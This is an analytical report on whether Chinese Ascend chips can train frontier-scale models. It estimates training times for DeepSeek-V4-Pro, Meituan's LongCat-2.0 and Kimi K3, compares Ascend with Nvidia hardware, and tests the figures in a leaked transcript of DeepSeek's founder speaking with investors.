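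Memory is a problem for large models even when few of their parameters are active. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a July paper from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, describes how the institute's engineers took DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which DeepSeek had already pre-trained, and trained it further on 910Cs to solve planning and scheduling problems. Their training method stores three extra 32-bit numbers for each parameter: a precise copy and two running averages used to update it. For 1.6 trillion parameters, that comes to about 19 terabytes. Each processor had 64 GB, so these numbers alone would fill the memory of about 300 processors.

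The engineers moved these extra numbers to the servers' ordinary memory and fetched them in pieces while the chips were calculating. Even so, memory use peaked at 52 to 55 GB per processor. The small memory would also have forced them to split each layer of the model among about four processors, which would then have had to keep exchanging partial results, but they found a way to split the attention layers between only two.

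Communication between processors was a larger burden, taking up 52% of their running time in a training step that the engineers profiled. Almost half of that time went on combining partial results and corrections, and more than a third on passing data from one stage of the model to the next, including waiting for slower stages. Sending tokens to the right experts, often considered the weak point of this type of model, took only 14.5% of the communication time. According to the paper, this share was low because of the fast links inside Huawei's supernode, a group of servers wired to work almost as one machine.

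Software caused much of the remaining loss. A training program consists of many small programs, called kernels, that each perform one kind of operation on the chip. The kernels for ordinary matrix multiplication kept the chip's matrix unit more than 85% busy. DeepSeek's unusual attention method needed its own kernel to work out corrections, which took 17% of the calculation time. This kernel spent most of its time collecting scattered data, and the arithmetic unit it relied on was busy for less than a tenth of that time. Developers have years of shared code for such problems on Nvidia's chips, but much less for Ascend. The Shenzhen team built an AI agent to rewrite and test the slow kernels.

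Together, the changes raised MFU from 11.67% to 34.22%. The team had started from a published open-source recipe, so a laboratory that uses the standard software without tuning it could need almost three times as long for the same run.

The figure of 34.22% is close to the 35 to 45% that Uptime Institute gives for well-optimised models, but it comes from post-training on a small cluster. The Shenzhen government had announced what appears to be the same project in June, with 1,000 chips, as James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reported. Even at 34.22% MFU, 1,000 910Cs would need more than a year to repeat V4-Pro's pre-training. Huawei's own engineers report a similar result on more chips in *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025): 30.0% MFU on about 6,000 Ascend processors, for a model with 718 billion parameters. Both figures come from teams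 with an interest in showing that Ascend works. (Huawei's similarly named *Pangu Ultra* (2025) is about a dense model, one that uses all its parameters for every token.)

As a cluster grows, it spends a smaller share of its time making progress. Suppose, using invented failure rates, that each chip fails once in three years and that every failure stops the whole cluster for ten minutes while it reloads the last saved copy of the model. With 1,000 chips, the cluster stops about once a day and loses less than 1% of its time. With 50,000 chips, it stops 46 times a day and loses almost eight hours, which leaves 68% of its time for progress. Huawei has reported cutting daily training failures by 70% and improving hardware utilisation by 1.5 times, but Cunningham notes that the company gave no baseline for either claim.

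### Meituan's LongCat-2.0

The largest training run that a company claims to have completed on Chinese chips came from Meituan, which is best known for food delivery. Its model card, Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*, describes a mixture of experts with 1.6 trillion parameters, about 48 billion of them active for each token. Meituan pre-trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens. The rule from the first section gives:

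6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The model card describes the training hardware only as "AI ASIC superpods" (an ASIC is a chip designed for one kind of task), without naming the chips or giving their number. Meituan announced that it used more than 50,000 domestic accelerators, according to TechRadar's *Chinese DoorDash rival smashes open source record with 1.6-trillion-parameter LLM*. In April, unnamed sources had put the number at 50,000 to 60,000, according to GMT8 Press, which cited the Chinese outlet Jiemian.

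Cunningham estimates that the run took about 33 days on 50,000 chips. He assumes that they were Ascend 910Bs or something similar, takes the 30% MFU from Huawei's Pangu work, and allows for progress during 40 to 75% of the elapsed time. His article does not give a peak speed, but EvoKernel's 320 trillion reproduces his result if the cluster made progress 74% of the time:

1.0 × 10²⁵ ÷ (50,000 × 320 × 10¹² × 0.30 × 0.74) ≈ 2.8 million seconds ≈ 33 days

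At this peak speed, 33 days is nearly the best case, because 74% is close to the top of Cunningham's range. At 40%, the run would take 61 days. If Meituan had reached only the 11.67% MFU of the untuned recipe in *SLAI T-Rex*, the run would have taken about five months.

| Input or result | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | about 48 billion | Meituan |
| Training tokens | more than 35 trillion | Meituan |
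| Number of chips | more than 50,000 | Meituan's announcement |
| Chip model | Ascend 910B or 910C | outside inference |
| MFU | 30% | Huawei's result for another model |
| Share of time making progress | 40 to 75% | Cunningham's assumption |
| Duration | about 33 days | calculated from the rows above |

It is uncertain which chip Meituan used. Meituan disclosed that its accelerators had less memory than an Nvidia H800, which has 80 GB, and Cunningham concludes that they were not 910Cs, which have 128 GB. But a 910C consists of two silicon dies with 64 GB each, and software can treat them as separate processors. For this reason, *DeepSeek-V4-Flash*, documentation for the model-running program SGLang, has users of Huawei's A3 series enter twice the number of cards. *SLAI T-Rex* also gives 64 GB as the memory of a 910C. If Meituan counted the same way, its chips could still be 910Cs.

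Other clues fit the 910C. XYZ Labs' *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* reports that online commentators settled on that chip because of the 64 GB per die and the speed of the network connections, though neither Meituan nor Huawei has confirmed it. According to Tabbit's summary of Meituan's technical blog, each supernode has up to 48 machines. At eight chips per machine, that makes up to 384 chips, the number of 910Cs in Huawei's CloudMatrix384 supernode.

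Meituan's own description of the effort offers a rough check. Its model card says that pre-training took "millions of accelerator-days", where one chip running for one day is one accelerator-day. Cunningham considers his base case of 1.7 million consistent with this. Taken literally, though, "millions" means at least two, which would be at least 40 days on 50,000 chips. Dividing the training compute by what the chips could have done in 2 million accelerator-days gives the largest share of peak speed that Meituan can have turned into progress:

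| What Meituan counted as an accelerator | Peak 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP per second) | Accelerator-days at 30% MFU and 74% progress | Share of peak if the run took 2 million accelerator-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | 320 | 1.6 million | 18% |
| One die of a 910C | 400 | 1.3 million | 15% |
| A whole 910C | 800 | 0.7 million | 7% |

Cunningham's assumptions amount to 22% of peak (30% × 74%). If Meituan used whole 910Cs, "millions" would imply that the run was about a third as efficient as he assumed. Assuming 910Bs or single dies instead gives an efficiency closer to his estimate, but the evidence doesn't settle which is right.

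Meituan clearly worked hard to get around weak chips. It divided the training among them in six ways, including one created for a 135-billion-parameter table that stores common sequences of tokens. The table lets the model look some things up instead of calculating them. Tabbit's summary also describes saving memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later. Meituan says the arrangement of its supernodes raised training speed by about 30%.

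Meituan also claims in the model card that the run had "no rollbacks or irrecoverable loss spikes". A loss spike is a sudden rise in the model's error, and a rollback means returning to an earlier saved copy and training again from there. Avoiding both would be impressive on so many chips, but the run could still have had ordinary stops and restarts. Meituan has not published the run's duration, MFU, failure rate or recovery time. Nobody outside the company can check these figures or the claim that it used no Nvidia chips.

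If Meituan's account is true, Chinese chips can already handle a pre-training run the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, since LongCat-2.0's run was within 10% of it in FLOP. The resulting models may not be equally good. Cunningham cites third-party tests that place LongCat-2.0 near Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well below the leading models. LongCat-2.0 compares better in Meituan's own table. On SWE-bench Pro, which tests how well models repair real software, it scores 59.5, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 54.2 but behind Claude Opus 4.8 at 69.2.

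### How many Ascend chips equal one Nvidia chip

According to a transcript leaked in July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, counted four Huawei chips as equal to one Nvidia Blackwell chip in a private meeting with investors. Cunningham considers that ratio reasonable for inference but much too generous to Huawei for training.

Inference speed depends mainly on memory bandwidth because a model generates its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch the active parameters and the stored record of the conversation. In training, the chip processes many tokens together and can use each parameter many times per fetch, so the limit becomes calculation speed, where Huawei is furthest behind. According to TecnoAndroid, Huawei's 950DT has half the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's GB200 but only 17% of its FP8 calculation speed.

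Cunningham compares the Ascend 950DT with the GB300, a later Blackwell product with about twice the memory and five times the raw calculation speed. In his model of the two systems, the GB300 has 2.9 to 3.3 times the inference output. For planning, he assumes that it takes three to five Ascends to match one GB300 in inference, and he estimates eight to ten for large-scale training.

DeepSeek has since published figures that support the inference ratio. On 1 December 2026 it released data from its live service, where 950DTs were running the V4.1 Flash model. *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元* (赵, 2026) reported that, at 80% load and off-peak prices, each Ascend earned 117.9 yuan an hour and an unnamed competing chip earned 318.1 yuan, a ratio of 2.7 Ascends to one. 赵 thinks the competitor is probably a B200 or GB200, because DeepSeek's software requirements list that family of Nvidia chips.

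DeepSeek applied the same prices to both chips, so the revenue figures compare output. They don't show which chip is more profitable. 联合早报's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速* points out that DeepSeek did not disclose what it paid for the chips, their electricity or their maintenance.

| Comparison | Ascend chips per Nvidia chip | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Memory size and bandwidth, 950DT and GB300 | about 2 | specifications (Cunningham) |
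| Raw calculation speed, 950DT and GB300 | about 5 | specifications (Cunningham) |
| Inference, 950DT and GB300 | 2.9 to 3.3 | model of both systems (Cunningham) |
| Inference revenue, 950DT and probably a B200 or GB200 | 2.7 | DeepSeek's live service (赵) |
| Large-scale training, 910C or 950DT and GB300 | 8 to 10 | model of both systems (Cunningham) |

The training ratio is the least certain. A fivefold gap in raw speed grows to eightfold or tenfold only if Nvidia's clusters also turn 1.6 to 2 times as large a share of their peak speed into useful training work. That difference is plausible when 50,000 Ascend chips exchange data at every step, but the estimate comes from Cunningham's model, and he cites no case of the same training run being done on both kinds of chip.

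The December data give some reason to think that the gap could narrow. Reading a long prompt is calculation-heavy because the model can process all the words together. TecnoAndroid puts the 950DT at 26,030 tokens per second on this task and Blackwell at 77,740, about three times as fast, although Blackwell's peak FP8 speed is almost six times the 950DT's. DeepSeek's engineers had spent months tuning the kernels. According to 赵, their attention kernel now uses 98.5% of the 950's available calculation speed while reading prompts. The Shenzhen team's problem kernel on the 910C used less than 10%. But training also requires correcting the model and waiting for 50,000 chips to finish each step, so better kernels would remove only part of the training gap.

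### A model the size of Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a more demanding test than LongCat. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and activates 104 billion per token, choosing 16 of its 896 experts. Moonshot has not said how many tokens it used, so Cunningham borrows LongCat's 35 trillion. The rule then gives:

6 × 104 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Cunningham's figure is 2.4 × 10²⁵, about 10% higher, and he does not explain the difference. He estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would need about 49 days for the run, with a range of 33 to 146 days depending on MFU and time lost to failures. With the lower compute figure, the run would take 45 days. The borrowed token count matters more. Each extra trillion tokens adds 1.4 days, so the same cluster would take 70 days if Moonshot actually used 50 trillion.

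The number format could matter even more. The estimate of 49 days fits a chip with a peak of about 517 trillion FLOP per second, assuming the same 30% MFU and 74% progress as in the LongCat calculation. That peak is half the 950DT's FP8 peak, as expected for 16-bit training. A laboratory that trained the whole model in FP8 and kept MFU at 30% could finish in about 24 days. Keeping MFU at 30% would be hard, because with faster arithmetic the chips spend a larger share of their time waiting for memory and connections.

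By the same estimate, finishing in 90 days would take about 27,000 chips, and finishing in 30 days about 81,000. Cunningham says 50,000 GB300s would take around five days. At that rate, about 5,000 GB300s would match the whole Ascend cluster. This helps explain why Chinese laboratories want to rent Nvidia's chips abroad and why Washington's November rule sets its threshold at only a few hundred of them.

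Training time becomes a serious constraint for larger models. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, a figure people have since often used as shorthand for a frontier model. K3 took about a quarter of that compute. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 200 days on 50,000 950DTs at the same efficiency.

These durations cover one successful run and leave out trial runs and post-training. Cunningham estimates that the final run may use a fifth or less of the programme's compute. At a fifth, a programme with a 49-day final run would need the entire cluster for 245 days, or about eight months. He concludes that 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950-class chips, available for much of a year, could support a programme of K3's size run mostly on domestic hardware.

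A cluster of that size is within China's reach. By peak speed, 50,000 950DTs equal about 26,000 H100e, and Huawei's Horinger campus already has a building that holds about 40,000 H100e. But the estimate for Horinger assumes older chips, and 950DTs are scarce. 聯合新聞網's *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年* (2026) reports that some companies that switched to Ascend in the previous two months must wait until the second half of 2027 for delivery. Chips from other Chinese brands could not easily make up the shortage in a single training run, but they could take over inference and smaller experiments.

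### Which chips trained DeepSeek V4, and which will train V5

DeepSeek has tried to train on Huawei's Ascend chips before. Officials encouraged it to use them after it released its R1 model in January 2025, according to three people familiar with the matter cited in *Upcoming DeepSeek AI model failed to train using Huawei’s chips* (Olcott and Wu, 2025). DeepSeek ran into persistent technical problems training R1's planned successor, R2, so it went back to Nvidia's chips for training and used Huawei's for inference.

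When DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026, it said it had optimised the model for Ascend. According to Cunningham, Reuters later reported that Ascend chips were used for some of the training. Huawei's statement did not specify the stage, which matters a great deal because much of post-training is inference, and Ascends do that fairly well. Cunningham concludes that the Huawei chips DeepSeek reportedly has could plausibly handle its inference and much of its post-training. He finds no proof that they were used for any of V4's pre-training, and thinks that both DeepSeek and Moonshot still keep Nvidia hardware for their most important runs. Will DePue's analysis, which traced the latest DeepSeek and Moonshot models to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, is consistent with this.

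The Shenzhen project shows that 910Cs can adjust all of V4-Pro's parameters. But a separate institute did the work, using a model that DeepSeek had already trained and published, so the project is not evidence about DeepSeek itself. In June, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported the project as an advance in post-training, while noting that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training.

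The strongest evidence for Huawei's role in V4 is about inference. DeepSeek's December data come from Huawei 950DT chips serving V4.1 Flash to users, and DeepSeek has published the code that runs on the chips.

Reports about DeepSeek's next model, V5, began on 3 November 2026, when the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily cited several industry sources. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) and 凤凰网's *DeepSeek V5预训练计划采用华为昇腾芯片* (2026) both describe training on Ascend as a plan, so neither is evidence that this training has begun. 凤凰网 specifies pre-training, and both outlets say that DeepSeek had until then used Ascend mainly for inference. If so, V4's pre-training ran on other chips, presumably Nvidia's. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, names the Ascend 950 as the main training chip.

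DeepSeek's software work fits such a plan. In September it released Ascend versions of its basic tools for calculation and for communication between chips, after working with Huawei on a supernode of 128 Ascend 950s, according to Expansión's *DeepSeek y Huawei se alían para reducir la dependencia de Nvidia* (2026). Inference needs many of the same tools, so the release doesn't show that training has begun. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, and possibly by 2027.

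In early December, 赵 still attributed the training plan to unnamed sources and wrote of it in the future tense. Huawei's schedule also makes an early start unlikely. 聯合新聞網 reported that Xu Zhijun, one of the company's rotating chairmen, said the 950DT supernodes meant for training were still in testing and were due to be supplied in volume at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. DeepSeek could run trials on early machines, but a full pre-training run on tens of thousands of 950DTs would probably have to wait until 2027.

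## Dividing a fixed amount of compute among projects: the case of DeepSeek

The training times so far assume that a laboratory uses its whole cluster for one final run. In practice, it divides its chips among four uses. It first runs trials with smaller models to test a new design, a different mix of text or a change in the software. It then carries out the final pre-training run, which produces the model it will release, and post-training. Once the model is out, the laboratory also needs chips to serve users. A laboratory that can't buy more chips whenever it wants can expand one of these uses only by taking chips from another.

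Published training costs usually cover only the final run. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in almost 2.8 million chip-hours, or about 57 days, and put the cost at about $5.6 million. That sum excludes earlier research and other experiments, as OKDIARIO's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU* reports. If the final run took a fifth of the programme's compute, the upper end of Cunningham's estimate, the whole programme used about 14 million chip-hours. DeepSeek has not published the actual share.

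### What a larger final run costs the rest of the programme

Turning round the rule for training compute gives the largest model that a stock of chips can train:

active parameters = chips × peak speed × MFU × seconds × share given to the final run ÷ (6 × training tokens)

A laboratory running 20,000 H100s at 35% MFU for 90 days could train a model with about 51 billion active parameters on 35 trillion tokens of text if it used a fifth of the chips' time for the final run.

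The company can get a bigger model in several ways. Doubling the training time to 180 days doubles the model's size, but the company then waits half a year for its next model. Doubling the final run's share of compute to two fifths has the same effect, but leaves a quarter less for everything else. Halving the amount of training text also allows twice the parameters, but gives the model less to learn from. Chinese laboratories commonly avoid these tradeoffs by adding experts while keeping the number of active parameters low.

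A small trial run uses little compute because compute depends on parameters multiplied by tokens. A trial with a tenth of the parameters and a tenth of the text uses a hundredth of the final run's compute. But some problems, such as loss spikes or slow communication among thousands of chips, appear only near full size. Engineers therefore also need some large trials, and one with half the parameters and half the text uses a quarter of the final run's compute.

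Suppose one laboratory spends all its compute on a single untested run, while another spends a share *f* on the final run and the rest on research that makes each FLOP of that run *g* times as useful. The second laboratory does better if *g* is greater than 1/*f*. If the final run gets a fifth of the compute, the research has to make each FLOP more than five times as useful. The requirement is lower in practice, because the findings also help with later models and an untested run may fail completely.

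Serving users competes for the same chips, and smaller models help here as well. Cunningham estimates that 16,000 Ascend chips could realistically process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day with V4-Flash, the smaller of DeepSeek's two V4 models, but only 3.1 to 4.8 trillion with V4-Pro. These totals include the prompts the model reads. He puts demand from DeepSeek's API and enterprise customers at 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day, excluding the free chatbot. Flash could handle all of that on the 16,000 chips, while Pro might need more than three times as many.

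Prices can also ration compute. OKDIARIO reported in its article on the leak that DeepSeek was preparing surcharges for peak hours. When customers move their work to quieter hours, DeepSeek needs to keep fewer chips ready for the peak.

### The leaked transcript

Most of what outsiders know about how DeepSeek rations its compute comes from a purported record of a four-hour online meeting between Liang Wenfeng and investors, which OKDIARIO dates to 20 May 2026. The full Chinese text on Gelonghui, a Chinese financial site, opens with a notice that neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed it. In the text, the host asks the investors not to pass on figures, such as the number of cards.

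Several other versions exist. Wallstreetcn's *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切* carries one that Tencent's technology news site edited into 118 numbered remarks. Sinocism (2026) translated a version by another Chinese outlet. Momentum Works, a research firm that publishes The Low Down, translated selected questions and answers into English and warned of possible errors or omissions. The versions agree on the main points, but they may all come from one recording, so their agreement is weak evidence that the recording is genuine.

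There are better reasons to think that the transcript is genuine. Two days after its supposed date, TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) reported that Liang had told investors much the same about his priorities. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do.) In the transcript, Liang says that DeepSeek's last release was probably at the end of April, which fits the V4 preview of 24 April. In July, DeepSeek suspended a second round of fundraising. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) cited people familiar with the matter, who said that Liang's frustration over online reports of his comments to investors was part of the reason. Bloomberg had not verified the transcript, and DeepSeek did not immediately respond to its questions.

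Even if the meeting took place as described, individual words and numbers may be wrong. The Chinese text looks like the output of speech-recognition software that got English names wrong. In one question, an investor says that matching "Office" and "MIS" is a fairly certain goal for a coding agent. The Low Down interprets "MIS" as Miles, which it describes as DeepSeek's own training software. Given the context, the investor more likely meant Opus and Mythos, two models made by the American company Anthropic. Some numbers are garbled too. In one passage Liang plans models with "150B, 156B or 255" active parameters (B stands for billion), while an investor later recalls a range of 150 to 250 billion, which is far more plausible.

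### Testing the figures

According to Gelonghui's text, Liang said that DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia "H" chips. Most had arrived in the previous month or two, and he expected many more in the coming months, nearly all from Nvidia. Huawei had also offered about 16,000 of its Ascend 950s. He said that the big internet companies might be getting well over 100,000 of these, though it isn't clear whether he meant each company or all of them together. He added that they needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did because DeepSeek could buy some "non-compliant" cards, but he did not say whose rules he meant.

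Liang estimated that the largest existing models have about 800 billion active parameters and the largest Chinese ones have tens of billions. He said training a model with 800 billion would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s or 200,000 Ascend 950s, not counting chips for research. The transcript gives no source for the 800 billion, and the leading American laboratories keep the sizes of their models secret, so that figure is harder to check than his estimate of the chips needed.

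If "H" means the H100, H800 or H200, which all have the same peak speed, 20,000 chips at 35% MFU perform about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a 30-day month. The table shows how long they would take to train models of various sizes on 35 trillion tokens each. None of these times come from DeepSeek. The column for the whole programme assumes that the final run uses a fifth of the programme's compute, and the last column uses Cunningham's estimate that 50,000 GB300s could perform 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in about five days.

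| Active parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Final run on 20,000 H100s | Whole programme on 20,000 H100s | Final run on 50,000 GB300s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 3.5 days | 18 days | 10 hours |
| 50 billion | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 18 days | 3 months | 2 days |
| 150 billion | 3.2 × 10²⁵ | 53 days | 9 months | 7 days |
| 250 billion | 5.3 × 10²⁵ | 88 days | 14 months | 11 days |
| 800 billion | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 9 months | almost 4 years | 35 days |

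The figures are consistent with each other. A 35-day run on 50,000 GB300s is a realistic plan for a company that wants the largest model it can get. If the software had wrongly transcribed 80 billion as 800 billion, the run would take less than four days, and Liang would have had no reason to ask for so many chips. The run would occupy all of DeepSeek's own chips for nine months, and the research would take years more.

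DeepSeek trains in the faster FP8 format, which could cut these times by almost half. But the times could also be too short, because the H100 columns exclude time lost to failures and restarts, and a developer would probably want more than 35 trillion tokens for a model sixteen times as large as V4-Pro. Even with the full benefit of FP8, an 800-billion programme on 20,000 H100s would take about two years.

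In Gelonghui's text, Liang says DeepSeek could force through a run of that size but could not do enough research beforehand. The limit that hardware sets on model size therefore depends on how much risk a laboratory accepts. Training an untested 800-billion model would force DeepSeek to stop every other project for most of a year, and the result might be worse than a smaller model that the engineers had prepared properly.

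The row for 50 billion is close to how DeepSeek works. Liang described two to three months as a comfortable interval between releases, and a whole programme at that size would occupy 20,000 H100s for about three months. He hoped to start training a model with 150 billion active parameters at the end of 2026 if things went well, and otherwise in 2027. The end of 2026 is seven months from May, a little less than the nine months in the table, but he was expecting more chips. The close fit is partly luck, because the chips also have to serve users and new releases often need no new pre-training.

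The most widely repeated limit on DeepSeek's compute is probably a transcription error. According to the text, DeepSeek has only enough resources for more experiments at the scale of "十B", or 10 billion active parameters. TechNews, a Taiwanese site, reported this as meaning that DeepSeek's compute can support only models of about 10 billion parameters. That can't be right, because V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and 20,000 H100s could pre-train a 10-billion model in half a week. In the next sentence of the Chinese text, Liang says that many experiments remain to be done at "几十B", meaning tens of billions, so the software, or whoever edited its output, probably dropped the character "几" from the earlier figure. Liang was also talking about the scale at which DeepSeek could run many experiments, not the largest model it could train once.

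Liang said that the 16,000 Ascends could train a model of DeepSeek's current generation but not the next. If they are 950DTs working at 30% MFU and making progress 74% of the time, as in Cunningham's estimates for other models, they would repeat V4-Pro's pre-training in about 59 days with 16-bit numbers. Training a model with 150 billion active parameters would take them 6.5 months. His judgement therefore holds up if the chips are 950DTs, but OKDIARIO notes that he did not specify the variant. Huawei designed only the 950DT for training, and the other variant, the 950PR, is meant for certain stages of inference.

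Liang's ratio of four Ascends to one Nvidia chip is harder to accept. OKDIARIO says that he never explained whether it applies to training or to answering users. But his own figures for the 800-billion run, 50,000 Nvidia chips or 200,000 Ascends, apply it to training. At Cunningham's ratio of eight to ten Ascends per Nvidia chip, the same run would take 400,000 to 500,000 Ascends to finish in the same time. Liang's 200,000 could still finish it in about 85 days, so he may have accepted a longer run.

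### Whether the new money could pay for the larger run

Liang said that DeepSeek could not afford to train the largest models even if it spent all 50 billion yuan (五百亿 in the Chinese text). An English version quoted in Hacker News' *DeepSeek pause fundraise after comments on compute gap to US leaked* mistranslates the figure as "five hundred billion yuan", about $74 billion, which is more than the whole company was worth. The correct figure matches the fundraising round that DeepSeek closed in June. TMTPost's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026) puts the round at more than 50 billion yuan, including 20 billion from Liang himself and 1 billion from a state fund, and says that the money will go mainly to compute, hiring and model development.

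At world prices, 50 billion yuan would be enough. SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M2.5/M2.7 · 每美元性能* puts the cost of a GB300 to a cloud company that owns it at $2.31 an hour. A run of 35 days on 50,000 of them would cost:

50,000 × 24 × 35 × $2.31 ≈ $97 million

That is just over 1% of the round. A programme five times as large would cost about $490 million. DeepSeek could own and run all 50,000 chips for five years, the lifetime Liang assumed for Nvidia's hardware, for about $5.1 billion. An outside customer would pay more than the owner's cost, but the final run would remain affordable unless the price rose many times over.

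In China, 50,000 Blackwell chips would cost at least 125 billion yuan at the autumn 2026 price reported by CNA, more than 20 million yuan for a server of eight. That is two and a half times the 50-billion-yuan round, before counting the building or electricity. H200s were cheaper, at a little over 6 million yuan for a server of eight, so 50 billion yuan would buy roughly 65,000 of them. At 35% MFU, those could finish the 800-billion run in about three months. But no seller in China is known to have had close to that many, and the big internet companies had received only about 10,000 each.

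Liang's remark is therefore reasonable if he meant a full programme using chips that DeepSeek could buy in China, but it goes too far if he meant that the money could never cover one final run. Elsewhere in the transcript he treats supply as the problem. He would gladly spend the whole funding round on Nvidia cards within six months, even at a premium, but he thought his purchasing team would do outstandingly well to spend even 20 billion yuan by the end of the year. He also said that DeepSeek had built all its clusters itself. If so, he was not counting on renting large clusters abroad, which was the closest alternative to buying compute at world prices until Washington's November rule.

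Serving such a model would also be a problem. Liang said DeepSeek could not afford to use a model that large even if it could gather the chips. An 800-billion model does about sixteen times as much work per token as V4-Pro. If output falls in proportion, 16,000 Ascends would process 0.2 to 0.3 trillion tokens a day, at most a tenth of the demand Cunningham estimates.

Scarcity also weakens the usual argument for using more chips to serve customers. Liang said that DeepSeek sets its prices so that a newly bought machine earns back its cost in about ten months. In a normal market, the company could use its chips to serve customers for ten months, spend the revenue on more chips, and then have twice as many for research. When there are no more chips to buy, the company can't turn that revenue into computing power, and its researchers have lost ten months of use of the original chips.

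### What DeepSeek puts first and last

In the transcript, Liang ranks coding agents first among products. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, for instance by writing a program, running it and correcting the mistakes. Liang wanted to put everything into a general-purpose agent, starting with coding because a coding agent can do many other things. In The Low Down's translation, he ranks specialised agents for finance or medicine lower. He also wanted each new model to be useful to DeepSeek's own engineers before anyone else, so that they could build the next one faster.

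DeepSeek's behaviour since the meeting fits this. At the end of July it released an updated V4 Flash with the same design and size as the April preview. According to Cunningham's article, the improvement came from more post-training, and DeepSeek says the new version clearly beats the preview of the much larger V4-Pro on several agent and coding tests. These are the company's own claims, but they show how a laboratory can improve a model without another large pre-training run.

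Continual learning is DeepSeek's main research goal. Current models stop learning when their training ends, so users have to explain the same background again in every new task. Liang contrasted this with a new employee, who needs two months to get to know a company and can then follow short instructions. He admitted that nobody had found a method that works. But the search needs few chips, because researchers are still looking for an idea. Liang calls it a "lucky dip", in The Low Down's translation, and anyone at the company may try their hand. Continual learning may therefore use very little of DeepSeek's compute, while the rest goes into building, adjusting and releasing models.

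The company also treats ideas that need little compute differently from those that need a lot. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, tasks that management assigns should take up no more than half of a researcher's time. Researchers may spend the other half on whatever interests them, as long as there is compute for it. Liang said that researchers who need little or no compute don't have to coordinate with anyone. Large experiments require coordination because they take chips from colleagues.

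Consumer products rank near the bottom of DeepSeek's priorities. The company gained a huge number of users in early 2025 and at one point considered no longer supporting them, but it kept the service going at low cost in case they became valuable later. Liang ruled out video generation, 3D and world models (systems that learn to predict how a scene or environment will change). The ability to handle images as well as text ranks in the middle. Liang called it important for products and said V4's successors would have it, but he did not think it raised the upper limit of a model's intelligence.

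Only some of these choices are evidence of a chip shortage. Liang said that video generation was good business but had nothing to do with the path to AGI, so he might have left it out even with ten times as many chips. Model size was the one decision he attributed directly to compute. He said that DeepSeek builds the largest model its resources can train, and he saw no sign that the gains from larger models were running out.

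### Labelled data, time and too many companies

Liang also named other limits, and more chips would not remove all of them. One is labelled data, which is examples that people have written, corrected or graded for post-training. DeepSeek needs experts to label the harder material, and Liang said they cost as much in China as in the United States. About half of the company's core researchers were working on labelling at the time, starting with the cheaper kinds of data.

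He gave two different explanations for the cause. In one answer he said that DeepSeek did not have enough capital to label data on the American scale. In a later one he said that money and chips had little to do with it, and that Chinese companies had started seriously only half a year earlier and could expand their labelling operations only so fast. The two answers are compatible if money limits the final size of a labelling operation and time limits its growth. Under either explanation, part of DeepSeek's gap in post-training would remain even if it received 50,000 GB300s tomorrow.

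But the data limit should ease sooner than the chip limit. Liang expected Chinese companies to have dealt reasonably well with their shortage of high-quality data within a year. He thought the shortage of production capacity for Chinese chips would last through 2028, though probably not for five years. He had reason to stress hardware, because he was explaining to investors why DeepSeek trailed its American rivals, and a shortage of chips is a more comfortable explanation than a shortage of talent. Still, his figures for DeepSeek's stock of chips support him.

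Time can partly replace compute, because a laboratory that follows others can see which methods worked and look for ways to do the same with less compute. Liang described DeepSeek's strategy as reaching the American level one to two years later with a twentieth of the computing power. He wanted to shorten the delay to six or even three months, using more compute than now but still only a fraction of what the Americans have. His figures for the present delay ranged from six months to two years within a few sentences, so they are rough estimates.

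He also thought that too many Chinese companies were training large models from scratch. He said the United States had perhaps three and China would eventually need only three or four. Chip estimates partly support his view. By Cunningham's estimate, 50,000 GB300s can do about as much training work as 160,000 H100s. That is eight times DeepSeek's stock but only about 6% of the 2.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk counted for China in April 2026. The country as a whole had enough chips for an 800-billion run, but no single laboratory is known to have had enough in one place.

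Duplication uses a lot of compute at the present scale too. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Meituan's LongCat-2.0 each took about 10²⁵ FLOP to pre-train. Their combined compute could instead have trained one model with about 93 billion active parameters on 35 trillion tokens.

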